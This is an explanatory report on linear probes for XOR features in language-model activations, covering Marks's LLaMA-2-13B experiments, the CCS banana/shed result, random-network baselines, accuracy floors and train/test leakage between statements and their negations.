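# Random-Network and Untrained-Model Baselines for Detecting XOR Representations

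## What it means to read an XOR out of a network

The exclusive-or, or XOR, of two yes-or-no properties is true when exactly one of them is true. A simple classifier can often recover the XOR of two unrelated properties of a text from a language model's internal state, even when the XOR has no evident use in the model. On LLaMA-2-13B, such classifiers have come close to perfect accuracy. Training may have led the network to compute the XOR, but the classifier may have computed it instead, or almost any network of that size and shape may make XORs recoverable as a side effect of mixing its inputs. To separate these possibilities, researchers use random-network and untrained-model baselines, which are control experiments that repeat the measurement on a network with no learned structure and compare the scores.

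### Activations, features and probes

Take the sentence "Alice: Lima is not in Peru." A language model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers: stacks of layers in which an attention module moves information between token positions and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules add their output to the vector that was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the update for one layer, which in simplified notation is

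h_next = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)).

The running sum h is the residual stream, and the numbers in it are activations. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. In a model of LLaMA's size, the vector at the final full stop contains several thousand numbers, and by the middle layers they depend on the whole sentence. Attention can carry information about the word "Alice" to that position, and the information can persist because later layers add to the sum rather than replacing it.

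A binary feature is a property of the input that is either 1 or 0. The basic features here are a, which is 1 when the sentence opens with "Alice" and 0 when it opens with "Bob", and b, which is 1 when the sentence contains "not". Their XOR, written a ⊕ b, is 0 for the example sentence because both features are 1. It is 1 for "Alice: Lima is in Peru." and for "Bob: Lima is not in Peru." It is hard to think of a use for grouping sentences this way.

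A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a network's activations h, adds a constant, and answers yes if the total is above zero (w · h + c > 0). Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant c but doesn't change the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares such probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe measures linear separability, meaning whether a flat boundary in activation space can separate the yes cases from the no cases.

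The restriction to flat boundaries matters a great deal because a sufficiently flexible classifier could compute a ⊕ b from almost any layer that still retained a and b, so its success would show very little about the network. The text of the sentence already determines a ⊕ b, and later layers cannot contain more information about the text than the text does, as Alain and Bengio point out. Depth changes the form of the information. Their example is a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code, where a person could recognize the danger in time to run only from the photograph. Barez and colleagues warn that complex probes make it hard to distinguish a property that the activations encode from one that the probe constructs. A linear probe can construct much less, and it cannot construct XOR from a and b alone.

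### Four corners of a square

Two binary features allow four combinations.

| Sentence | a | b | a AND b | a OR b | a ⊕ b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: Lima is in Peru. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice: Lima is in Peru. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob: Lima is not in Peru. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice: Lima is not in Peru. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we plot a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical, their four possible combinations are the corners of a square. AND is true only at the top right, and the line a + b = 1.5 separates that corner from the other three. OR is false only at the bottom left, which the line a + b = 0.5 separates from the rest. For XOR, the true corners lie on one diagonal and the false corners on the other, so no single line separates the true corners from the false ones.

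Suppose a line could separate XOR's true corners from its false ones, with a score w₁a + w₂b + c that was positive at the true corners and negative at the false ones. The scores at the true corners, (1,0) and (0,1), add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, which would have to be positive. The scores at the false corners, (0,0) and (1,1), add up to the same expression, which would have to be negative, so no such line exists. A line can still get three of the four corners right, so an XOR probe has a floor of 75 per cent rather than 50 when a and b are perfectly decodable and the four combinations are equally common.

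It is tempting to think that thousands of dimensions must solve the problem. They don't, at least not by themselves. Suppose the activation is a fixed vector, plus a vector p whenever a is true, plus a vector q whenever b is true:

h = u + a p + b q.

The four possible values of h are the corners of a parallelogram no matter how many numbers h contains, so the proof above still applies. A linear probe for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" can classify at most three of the four corners correctly, however cleanly the network represents the two features and however large the space is.

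### The third direction

What the parallelogram lacks is any part that depends on a and b jointly. Add one:

h = u + a p + b q + ab r.

The product ab is 1 only when both features are true, so r is the difference between the actual activation for "Alice" with "not" and the activation predicted from the separate effects of the two words. If h₁₀ is the activation when a is true and b is false, and so on, then r = h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀, which is called the interaction term. Any four activation vectors fit the formula with a suitable choice of u, p, q and r, so the formula assumes nothing about how the network works, and the substantive question is whether r is zero.

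If r points out of the plane of the parallelogram, it lifts one corner. In the simplest coordinates the corners are now (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,1), with ab on the third axis, and the plane a + b − 2ab = 0.5 separates XOR. The left-hand side is 0 at the two false corners and 1 at the two true ones. Checking the four cases in this way gives an identity, derived here:

a ⊕ b = a + b − 2ab.

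The fourth corner could also shift within the plane and make XOR linearly separable. But for any four points in a plane, no three of them on a line, there is exactly one division into two groups that no line can separate (a case of Radon's theorem). If the shift makes XOR separable, a line can therefore no longer separate a, or b, or one of the functions that pick out a single corner, such as AND. With a third direction, all of these functions are linearly separable at once.

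Because of this identity, anything that makes the product ab linearly readable alongside a and b also makes the XOR readable. No further computation is needed, since a probe only has to add the three readouts with weights 1, 1 and −2. The network therefore doesn't need a component that computes XOR, only some nonlinear step that responds to the two features together. A single artificial neuron can compute the product. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that ReLU(a + b − 1) equals ab, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The paper also relies on the more general fact that the output of any Boolean circuit is a linear combination of ANDs.

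AND is already separable in the flat square, but this does not make XOR separable, because the identity needs a linear readout that equals AND's value at every corner. The line a + b = 1.5 puts the AND corner on its own side, but the score a + b takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 at the four corners, and the identity needs 0, 0, 0 and 1. No linear function of a and b takes those values, by the same diagonal argument as before. Hänni and colleagues formalize this difference between separating a feature's cases and reading out its value. A feature has a weak linear representation if a flat boundary separates its true and false cases. It has an ε-linear representation if some linear readout comes within ε of the feature's actual value, 0 or 1, on every input. They show that two features can each have a weak linear representation while their AND does not, even after a further MLP layer.

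With the stronger kind of representation the identity survives some error. If the readouts of a, b and ab are each within ε of the truth, the combined readout for XOR is within 4ε, because the error in ab counts twice. A cut at one half then classifies every input correctly as long as ε is no more than one eighth. (This bound, too, is a calculation made here.)

The interaction also doesn't need to be large for a probe to read the XOR. If the four corners are equally common, averaging the four-term formula over them gives a difference of exactly half of r between the mean activations for XOR-true and XOR-false inputs. For the basic feature a, the corresponding difference is p plus half of r. If r is a tenth as long as p, the XOR gap is a twentieth of the length of p, and XOR has low salience: activations vary little along its direction. A probe can still classify it perfectly if the other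 variation in that direction is even smaller. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much capacity a network devotes to an XOR.

### Decodable, learned, used

Reports of successful probes tend to conflate three claims about an XOR. The first is that the XOR is decodable, meaning that a linear probe predicts it on held-out data better than the relevant baseline. The second is that the network computes it because training rewarded the computation. The third is that the network uses it, so removing it from the activations would change the output. Probe accuracy is direct evidence only for decodability.

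Work outside the XOR literature also shows that a property can be decodable from a network without having been learned. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the resulting models. The network may not even need training. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained small image classifier for handwritten digits, the probe's test error fell from 8 per cent at the input to 2 per cent after random layers, with most of the gain at the first ReLU. Digits differ from XORs of unrelated words, but the result shows that a nonlinear step with random weights can make a category easier to separate with a flat boundary. In a middle case, training rewards some other computation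 and produces the XOR as a by-product, so the XOR depends on learned structure even though it was never rewarded itself.

Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by intervening on its activations. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, the researcher subtracts each activation's component along the probe's direction and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. Activation patching instead copies that component from one input's activation into another's. A change in the output is evidence that the network uses the feature, but no change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

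These tests and probes sometimes give different results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little from the object tokens, yet patching those tokens flipped the answer. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the object tokens, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a probe for true and false statements in a language model and found that the components best aligned with the probe's direction did not necessarily drive the model's behaviour. Neither study concerns XORs. For XORs, Hänni and colleagues suggest that a probe may be detecting features that no later computation uses, but they did not test this possible explanation on a language model.

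The controls in the rest of the literature test whether an XOR is decodable or whether it is learned, and each is meant to rule out a particular rival explanation. Comparison with the floor rules out a probe that reads a and b separately and accepts one wrong corner. The shuffled-label control, which trains the same probe on the same activations with randomly permuted labels, guards against a probe with enough free weights to fit anything. A control task, which Belinkov credits to Hewitt and Liang, assigns arbitrary but consistent labels, such as one coin flip for each word in the vocabulary, to guard against a probe that has memorised which words go with which answer. A frozen random layer tests whether nonlinear mixing by arbitrary weights is enough to produce the interaction term. Newgas (2025) used one in *Compressed Computation*, fixing the first layer of a toy model at random values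 and training only the readout. A scrambled network, whose trained weights the researcher has shuffled within each parameter, or a freshly initialised one tests whether a whole language model's architecture and the general scale of its weights would yield the XOR without any learning.

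## The finding to be tested: XOR probes on trained language models

The claim that language models make arbitrary XORs decodable arose from a debate about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method Burns and colleagues proposed for finding out what a model knows without using labelled answers. In the Google DeepMind paper *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued that CCS instead finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. One of their experimental results seemed impossible to an outside reader unless the model encoded an XOR.

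### Banana and shed

CCS works on contrast pairs. The researcher takes a question, such as whether a film review is positive, and writes two texts that differ only in the answer, "positive" in x⁺ and "negative" in x⁻. A linear probe followed by a squashing function gives each text a number p between 0 and 1, and training minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The squared bracket penalises a pair whose two numbers don't add up to one, and the minimum penalises a probe that outputs one half for everything. Before training, a normalisation step subtracts the average x⁺ activation from every x⁺ and the average x⁻ activation from every x⁻, so that the probe can't just learn to detect which answer the text contains.

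Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the questions and "Shed" for the other half. They took activations from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind language model, and ran each method with 50 random seeds. Accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment dropped to 50 per cent, which is chance. In a substantial number of the CCS runs, the classifier perfectly separated the reviews ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

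Sam Marks, who had built datasets with Max Tegmark for studying how language models represent truth, didn't see how this could happen. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives them the same number, which the loss penalizes. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the probe had learned the XOR of the added word and the answer.

| End of the text | Probe for "Banana" | Probe for "Banana" ⊕ "negative" |
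|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |

With these values, the plain banana probe has a loss of 2 on each banana pair and 1 on each shed pair, while the XOR probe has zero loss on both. CCS then classifies a question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which for the XOR probe gives 1 on every banana question and 0 on every shed question. The researcher therefore sees a classifier that separates banana from shed, although the probe's output for each statement is the XOR. The paper proves that a probe of this form exists for any yes-or-no property of the questions, but not that a linear probe can express it. For a linear probe to do so, the XOR had to be linearly separable in Chinchilla's activations.

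A second result from the same texts is arguably better evidence of an interaction. Farquhar and colleagues also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the differences between the two activations in each pair. Let a stand for "Banana" and b for "negative" in the formula h = u + a p + b q + ab r. The difference between the two activations is then −(q + a r). The word's separate effect p cancels and normalisation removes the averages, so only the interaction term r can still distinguish banana from shed. (This derivation is this report's own and ignores the rescaling by the standard deviation that is also part of the normalisation.) The top principal component separated banana from shed with high accuracy, so the interaction seems to have been the largest source of variation left in those differences.

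Shah's explanation was that a network with separate directions for a, b and a ⊕ b can read off any Boolean function of the two features linearly, which could help later layers. He also had a reason specific to this setting, which is that when a "Yes" or "No" follows a statement, whether the answer is right depends on an XOR of the answer and the statement's truth. He did not claim that the pattern holds for all features, since he thought a third direction might sometimes use too much capacity. He speculated that the pattern would recur in other natural contexts, but the team had not investigated this.

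Marks named the stronger claim "representation of arbitrary XORs", or RAX. It holds that a model that linearly represents a and b also linearly represents a ⊕ b, even when a ⊕ b isn't useful to the model. By "linearly represents" he meant only that an accurate linear probe exists, a weaker sense than he would normally use. He thought RAX was absurd and set out to refute it.

### The LLaMA-2-13B experiment

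In January 2024, Marks reported that he had failed. He used sentences from two of his own datasets, cities and neg_cities, which hold 1,500 statements each. Each statement in cities places a city in a country, correctly or incorrectly, and neg_cities contains the negations. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the cities statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Every sentence then had three features: has_alice, has_not, and label, which is 1 when the statement is true.

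He ran the sentences through LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, and recorded the layer 14 residual stream at the final full stop, which gave 5,120 numbers per sentence. He trained the probes by logistic regression on 80 per cent of the data and tested them on the other 20 per cent, about 600 sentences. The XOR probes reached perfect or very nearly perfect accuracy.

A test set of 600 sentences is large enough that a probe with a true accuracy of 75 per cent could not reach near-perfect accuracy by luck. It would get about 450 sentences right, with a standard deviation of about 11 (calculated here). Pairing the sentences also guards against memorisation. A statement and its negation name the same city and have the same speaker, so has_alice ⊕ has_not always takes opposite values on them. If a probe memorised the XOR value that went with a city in a training sentence, it would get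 that sentence's negation wrong in the test set.

The three features are not equally good evidence for RAX. In this dataset, the XOR of has_not and label is 1 exactly when the city is in the named country, whether or not the sentence denies it. For example, "Chicago is not in the United States" is false and contains "not", so the XOR is 1, and Chicago is in the United States. A model that judges negated statements would plausibly compute this XOR as an intermediate step. Marks relied mainly on has_alice ⊕ has_not, for which he could think of no natural interpretation. Shah was less sure that people can tell what helps predict the next word, and suggested that a model might routinely XOR features with "not" to capture its effect.

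Another variant partly answers that objection. Marks had LLaMA-13B generate random text, then appended "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". The features were has_true and has_banana, neither of which is a negation. In a different variant, he moved "Alice" or "Bob" to the end of the sentence and took the activation over the name. As in every other case he checked on the trained model, he found probes for the XORs with perfect or near-perfect accuracy. Probes on a scrambled copy of the model did not reach that accuracy.

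These results come from one researcher's informal write-up, which was not peer reviewed. The main experiment used one model and one layer. But Marks released his data and code, and the experiment is easy to repeat for anyone who can run the model.

### Subtracting the effect of "not"

Marks also normalised the activations for his own sentences in the way CCS does. He subtracted the mean activation of the negated sentences from each of them, and did the same separately for the sentences without "not". This gives the two groups the same average, and a linear probe can no longer classify has_not well. Probes for has_alice ⊕ has_not and has_not ⊕ label still worked.

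The four-term formula shows why the XOR can survive. (The derivation is made here.) With a for has_alice and b for has_not, and the four combinations equally common, subtracting the group means leaves these average activations:

| | a = 0 (Bob) | a = 1 (Alice) |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 (no "not") | −p/2 | p/2 |
| b = 1 ("not") | −(p + r)/2 | (p + r)/2 |

If r is zero, the two rows are identical. The activations then contain information only about the speaker, and no probe can do better than chance on the XOR. If r is not zero and points in a different direction from p, the four averages are again the corners of a parallelogram, but in different positions. The two sentences without "not" are now at diagonally opposite corners, as are the two with "not", so no line can separate the two values of has_not. The two values of the XOR now lie on opposite sides of the parallelogram, so a line can separate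 them.

The test is therefore stricter than the original experiment in one respect, because centring lowers the floor from 75 per cent to 50. The result also implies that the difference between an Alice sentence and a Bob sentence points in noticeably different directions depending on whether the sentence contains "not". Weakening the Alice signal in negated sentences would not have produced this result, because p and p + r would still be parallel.

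### How prominent the XOR is

Marks's PCA plots give a rough idea of how salient the XOR is. PCA orders components by variance. In these plots, has_not lies along the 1st component and has_alice along the 3rd, while their XOR starts to show only from about the 6th. The published plot of the XOR covers components 7 to 10.

This fits the idea that the basic features are more salient than their XOR, which both Marks and Shah found plausible. However, the evidence is visual, and the rank of a component shows only the order of the variances, not how much they differ. The order is also specific to this dataset, in which half of the sentences contain "not" by design. One commenter on the experiment doubted that the difference in variance looked large enough to explain why probes usually generalise, while noting that the groups were still partly mixed in the XOR plot.

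### Why RAX would be bad news for probes

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on data in which b is always false. a and a ⊕ b are then identical on the training data, so if both have directions in the activations, logistic regression uses both. The researcher then applies the probe to data in which b is always true. There a ⊕ b is the opposite of a, so the part of the probe that relies on the XOR pushes the prediction toward the wrong answer. If the two directions are orthogonal and equally salient, their contributions cancel and accuracy falls to 50 per cent. Since b can be any feature that is constant in the training data, such as the topic or the speaker, Marks argued that RAX without further assumptions implies that probes should break under almost any change of data, but in practice they often don't.

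Differences in salience are the obvious way out, and a small calculation made here shows how far they go. Let activations differ by a distance A along the direction for a and by a distance X along an orthogonal direction for the XOR. A probe trained with b false weights the two directions in proportion to A and X. When b becomes true, its margin (how far a typical example lies from the decision boundary) shrinks by the factor

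(A² − X²) / (A² + X²).

At X = A the margin is zero, which gives Marks's 50 per cent accuracy. At X = A/2 the probe keeps 60 per cent of its margin, and at X = A/10 it keeps 98 per cent. Without noise, the probe classifies every example correctly as long as the basic feature is stronger than the XOR. Shah made the same point, that a more salient a could still outweigh a reversed XOR. With noise, losing margin lowers accuracy, so the seriousness of the threat depends on how much margin the probe loses.

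Newgas gives a related reason, based on a small constructed network. In that network, reading out the XOR takes weights of up to 40/3, compared with 4 for the basic feature, and the sum of the squared weights is nearly six times as large (calculated for this report). Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it should favour the basic feature when both fit the data. Nobody seems to have measured the corresponding weights in a language model.

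In Marks's transfer tests, a probe for label trained only on "Alice:" sentences worked well on "Bob:" sentences, but a probe trained only on sentences without "not" did much worse on negated ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) later found a more severe version of this failure in truth probes trained on simple affirmative statements and tested on negated ones. It scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement ranks above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect inversion. Probes from layer 4 onward were nearly perfect on affirmative statements, but those from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated ones. The failure disappeared in the middle layers.

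Label ⊕ has_not would produce an AUROC of 0. In the early layers, the probe has apparently learned whether the fact behind the sentence is right, ignoring the "not", which matches the sentence's truth only when the sentence isn't negated. This is the mechanism Marks described, in its most extreme form. But it involves the one XOR in his experiment that has a clear use, so it doesn't show that useless XORs harm transfer similarly, and his Alice-to-Bob result suggests that they may not. The failure may also vary between models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that transfer from affirmative to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the kind of probe.

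### All XORs, or only some

Marks also worried about how many features RAX would imply. If a model represents a, b and c, and RAX applies to its own results, then the model also represents a ⊕ b ⊕ c, and so on for every group of features. Ten basic features would then produce 1,013 XORs, 45 of them XORs of pairs. Shah expected the pattern to stop at pairs or fade quickly beyond them, because XORs of many features would be less useful and less likely to arise by accident.

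A commenter used Forster's theorem on sign matrices to show that if N binary features can occur in every combination, making all of their XORs linearly separable takes on the order of 2^(N/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, which by this report's calculation is enough for at most 24 such features, and a language model surely represents more than 24. The strongest form of RAX, in which it is applied repeatedly to its own output, is therefore false for any model of this size. The bound does not rule out linear representations of XORs of pairs, which are all that Marks's experiments need.

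### Attempts to repeat the result

The only reported attempt at a close replication on another large model failed. A commenter took 100,000 Amazon product reviews, prepended "Alice" or "Bob" in the same way, and probed an unnamed internal model for the XOR of the speaker and the review's sentiment. Probes reached 90 per cent accuracy or more on each basic feature. Their accuracy on the XOR varied by layer but never exceeded 75 per cent, which is no higher than the floor.

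It is hard to know how much weight this non-replication deserves. The commenter expressed low confidence in it and promised an update, and Marks asked for the data to try on LLaMA-2-13B, but neither seems to have published a result. The two experiments differ in the model, the variety and length of the texts, and the kind of feature. The word "not" is a single token that is either present or absent, whereas sentiment is spread over a whole review and the probes detect it with some error. The non-replication could mean that some models don't make such XORs decodable. It could also mean that RAX is a much narrower claim, which holds for clear-cut properties of short, uniform sentences but not for vaguer properties of ordinary text.

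Nobody appears to have published a replication on a language model released in 2025 or 2026, but code for a broader study exists. According to its description, *geometry of truth*, a modified copy of Marks's repository, is meant for investigating RAX. It adds new datasets and support for any transformer on Hugging Face and for training checkpoints of the Pythia models. The description includes no findings.

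## Score floors: what a probe reaches without any XOR information

A linear probe can score 75 per cent on the XOR of a and b when the activations contain only a and b. The attempted replication on Amazon reviews, which reached at most 75 per cent, may therefore not have detected any XOR information. The highest score possible without that information depends on how common each of the four combinations of a and b is, and on how well a probe can read each feature separately.

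### Giving up one corner

By the diagonal argument, a linear probe gets at most three of the four corners right when the effects of a and b simply add. It can give up any one of the four:

| The probe answers yes when | In words | Corner it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| a + b > 0.5 | a or b | (1,1) |
| a + b < 1.5 | not both | (0,0) |
| a − b > 0.5 | a but not b | (0,1) |
| b − a > 0.5 | b but not a | (1,0) |

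A linear probe without XOR information scores highest when it misclassifies only the rarest combination of the two features, so the floor is 1 minus that combination's share of the data. When the four combinations are equally common, the floor is 75 per cent.

The same argument applies to real activations, which don't sit at four exact points. Each sentence has four versions, with "Alice" or "Bob" and with or without "not". If the effects of these two changes on the activations add for a given sentence, a linear probe classifies at most three of its versions correctly. The probe's average accuracy over such sentences is therefore at most 75 per cent, even if the effects differ from one sentence to the next.

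The floor can be much higher when the four combinations of features are not equally common. Suppose half the sentences in a dataset open with "Alice" and, independently, a tenth contain "not". The two combinations without "not" then make up 45 per cent of the data each, and the two with "not" 5 per cent each. The XOR is true for exactly half of the sentences, so guessing scores 50 per cent. But a probe that detects only whether a sentence opens with "Alice" scores 90 per cent, and an OR-type probe scores 95 per cent. Marks avoided this problem by making the four combinations equally common. In natural text, where most features are rare, a researcher would have to resample the data or give the accuracy on each combination equal weight.

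### When a or b is hard to read

The 75 per cent floor assumes that a and b are perfectly decodable, but a probe's XOR accuracy can be calculated without that assumption. The XOR equals a where b is false and the opposite of a where b is true. With balanced data, the probe's XOR accuracy is therefore the average of its accuracy on a where b is false and its error rate on a where b is true.

Suppose that a shifts the activations by the same vector whatever b is, and that the remaining variation doesn't depend on a. A probe that leans towards yes when a is true then does so in both halves, so its error rate on a in the second half is at most 50 per cent. Let A be the best accuracy a linear probe can reach on a with b held fixed, and B the same for b. The XOR accuracy is at most (A + ½)/2, and swapping the two features gives the same limit with B. The floor (derived here) is therefore at most

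¼ + ½ × min(A, B).

The formula gives a floor of 75 per cent when both features are perfectly decodable, 70 per cent when the harder one is decodable with 90 per cent accuracy, and 50 per cent when one of them is not decodable. For example, if no probe can read from a network whether a statement is true, the floor for has_alice ⊕ label is 50 per cent. These values are upper limits on the true floor. If a probe reads each feature as a yes-or-no signal that is right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, an OR-type probe reaches only 66 per cent.

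The reported figures are too rough to show whether the Amazon result reflects a weak XOR signal. The commenter reported only that each basic feature reached at least 90 per cent. If sentiment was decodable at 90 per cent in the best layer, the floor there was no higher than 70 per cent, and a score of 75 would suggest a weak XOR signal. If sentiment was decodable at close to 100 per cent, the same score would not.

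Accuracy at each corner would be more informative than overall accuracy. Under the same assumptions, a probe without XOR information scores 50 per cent or less on at least one corner, because its accuracies on two corners that share a value of b add up to at most 100 per cent. An OR-type probe scores 100 per cent on three corners and 0 on the fourth, while a weak XOR probe might score 75 per cent on all four. Both have an overall accuracy of 75 per cent, but only the weak XOR probe requires the activations to depend on a and b jointly.

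### Excess over the floor

To compare scores from datasets with different floors, it helps to rescale them:

excess = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

The excess is 0 at the floor and 1 at perfect accuracy. If the probe still correctly classifies the three corners it could get right without XOR information, the excess is the fraction of the fourth corner's examples that it also classifies correctly.

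| Accuracy | Excess over a floor of 50% | Over 75% | Over 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.50 | 0 | −4 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3 |
| 98% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The middle column applies to balanced data with perfectly decodable features, where an accuracy of 80 per cent is only a fifth of the possible improvement over the floor. The interpretation of near-perfect scores, like those on LLaMA-2-13B, hardly depends on whether the floor is 50 or 75 per cent. The last column applies to the dataset in which only a tenth of the sentences contain "not", where even a probe with 98 per cent accuracy gets two fifths of the rarest corner wrong.

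### The floor for reading out a value

Some experiments on toy models measure how close a linear readout comes to the feature's actual value, 0 or 1, and not just whether it falls on the right side of a boundary. Hänni and colleagues call this stricter standard an ε-linear representation. The floor is then the smallest worst-case error of any affine function of a and b (a weighted sum plus a constant).

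For any affine function f, the alternating sum f(0,0) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(1,1) is zero. For AND it is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, and for XOR it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. If an affine function approximates AND or XOR with an error of at most ε at each corner, the alternating sums can differ by at most 4ε, so ε is at least 1/4 for AND and 1/2 for XOR.

Both limits are attainable. The function (a + b)/2 − 1/4 takes the values −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, so it differs from AND by exactly 1/4 at every corner. For XOR, the constant 1/2 is optimal. A linear function of a and b therefore approximates XOR no better than a constant does, although it can classify three of the four corners correctly. If the score is mean squared error over equally common corners, the same two functions are still the best, and the floors are 1/16 for AND and 1/4 for XOR.

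For AND, an error of 0.2 is therefore only slightly lower than that of the best affine function, which is the most a layer with no nonlinearity could offer. For XOR, it is less than half the best affine function's error.

### Why a trained probe can miss its own floor

Some linear probe can reach the 75 per cent floor, but logistic regression won't necessarily find that probe. Its training loss depends on the probabilities it assigns, not on how many corners it gets right. With equally common corners and no interaction term, the loss is lowest when the probe gives every input a probability of one half, because any weight on a or b that helps at one corner hurts just as much at another.

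A real training set is never perfectly balanced, so the fitted weights will differ slightly from zero. If the imbalance is small and the fit is unpenalised, the probe correctly classifies the corners that are over-represented in the training data and misclassifies the under-represented ones (a calculation made for this report). One, two or three corners may be over-represented, giving an accuracy of roughly 25, 50 or 75 per cent. Marks remarked that a probe can automatically get at least 75 per cent by computing "has_alice or has_not". Such a probe exists, but training may not find it, so a score of 55 per cent on the XOR is normal for a control network.

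A score below the floor therefore doesn't prove that XOR information is absent. A probe that kept scoring 65 per cent across many training sets might be detecting a weak signal. Confirming this would require the accuracies at the four corners or a comparison with a suitable control, because a probe without that signal could reach the same overall accuracy.

### Scores below 50 per cent

Some probes that Marks trained on his scrambled network scored well below 50 per cent. A reader asked in the comments how this was possible, since a probe that finds nothing useful should predict the more common class and be right at least half the time. Another commenter found the scores suspicious enough to run a separate experiment.

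Marks suggested that the probes had overfitted to individual words. If the training set happens to contain more true statements about India than false ones, a probe may learn that "India" means true. The word has no correlation with truth in the full dataset, so the test set must then contain more false statements about India than true ones. The reader objected that this shouldn't matter with large, independent samples. Marks acknowledged that randomly splitting a dataset as small as his makes the training and test sets dependent on each other. The reader agreed, and gave the example of a dataset with ten statements about India, five true and five false.

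If two of the ten statements in that example are held out at random, the probe's expected accuracy, calculated for this report, is 5/18, or 28 per cent. The two test statements have the same truth value with probability 4/9. If both are false, the training set contains five true statements and three false ones, so the probe predicts "true" and gets both test statements wrong. With probability 5/9, the test set contains one of each, the training set is tied, and the probe gets half of the test statements right. With a hundred such statements, the expected accuracy would be about 42 per cent, and with a thousand about 47.5 per cent. The effect is large only when the probe relies on words that occur in a handful of sentences, and a list of cities contains many such words.

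### Statements and their negations

The same effect is stronger in Marks's dataset. Every statement is paired with its negation, which has the same city, country and speaker but the opposite truth value. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the training label for that city and country will apply it to the test statement. That prediction is correct only if negation leaves the label unchanged.

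Imagine a probe that does nothing else, and a split that assigns each sentence to training with probability 80 per cent, regardless of where its twin goes. Four times in five the twin of a test sentence is in the training set, and otherwise the probe guesses. The expected scores (also derived here, not taken from Marks) are:

| Label | Under negation | Score from memorising alone |
|---|---|---|
| has_alice | stays the same | 90% |
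| has_not | flips | 10% |
| label | flips | 10% |
| has_alice ⊕ has_not | flips | 10% |
| has_alice ⊕ label | flips | 10% |
| has_not ⊕ label | stays the same | 90% |

These cases are extremes. A real probe will memorise only in part and will combine what it memorises with the features it can read, but memorisation will still push its scores on label and has_alice ⊕ has_not below chance and its score on has_not ⊕ label above chance.

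Leakage between twins therefore cannot explain the near-perfect scores for has_alice ⊕ has_not on the trained model. The result for has_not ⊕ label is weaker evidence, because a probe could reach 90 per cent with no information about truth or negation. The floor for that XOR is 75 per cent only if both twins in each pair are on the same side of the train/test split.

It isn't certain whether the test sentences had counterparts in the training data, meaning the same statement with the negation added or removed. Marks described the training data as 80 per cent of the statements plus 80 per cent of the negations. If he drew the two samples independently, most test sentences had a counterpart in training, but if he drew the same rows from both files, none did. The documentation for the code behind Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* doesn't describe how the split works.

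The low scores suggest that some statements were separated from their negations when the data was split into training and test sets. A pair kept together in the training set contributes one true and one false statement about the same country, so "India" would appear equally often in both and a probe could not learn to associate it with true statements. Marks's explanation for the low label scores therefore only works if at least some pairs were split. This evidence is indirect, because a probe that could read the combination of "India" and "not" might still overfit with the pairs intact.

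### Splitting the data and reporting the error

The most direct remedy is to keep both members of each pair on the same side of the split. For label, this removes both the twin effect and the correlation with single country names. For has_not ⊕ label, it removes the spurious boost. More generally, versions of a text that differ only in the features under study should stay on the same side.

A commenter on Marks's experiment proposed a different fix: drawing the training and test sets with replacement from the full dataset, with perhaps 500 training and 100 test examples from each file. This makes the two samples independent but lets them overlap somewhat, which the commenter considered acceptable. The fix works well for labels that flip under negation, because a test sentence and its twin are equally likely to be in the training set, so a memorising probe averages 50 per cent. But for has_not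 ⊕ label, memorising either sentence gives the right answer. At least one of them is in the training set about 49 per cent of the time, so the memorising probe scores about 74 per cent (calculated here). Anyone who compared that with a chance level of 50 per cent would wrongly see a strong effect.

More data also helps, because chance correlations between words and labels shrink as the number of sentences per word grows. Marks later repeated the probing on 10,000 generated inputs, mainly to check that the very low scores would not recur in a larger dataset. But adding more pairs doesn't fix the twin problem, because each test sentence is still just as likely to have its twin in the training set.

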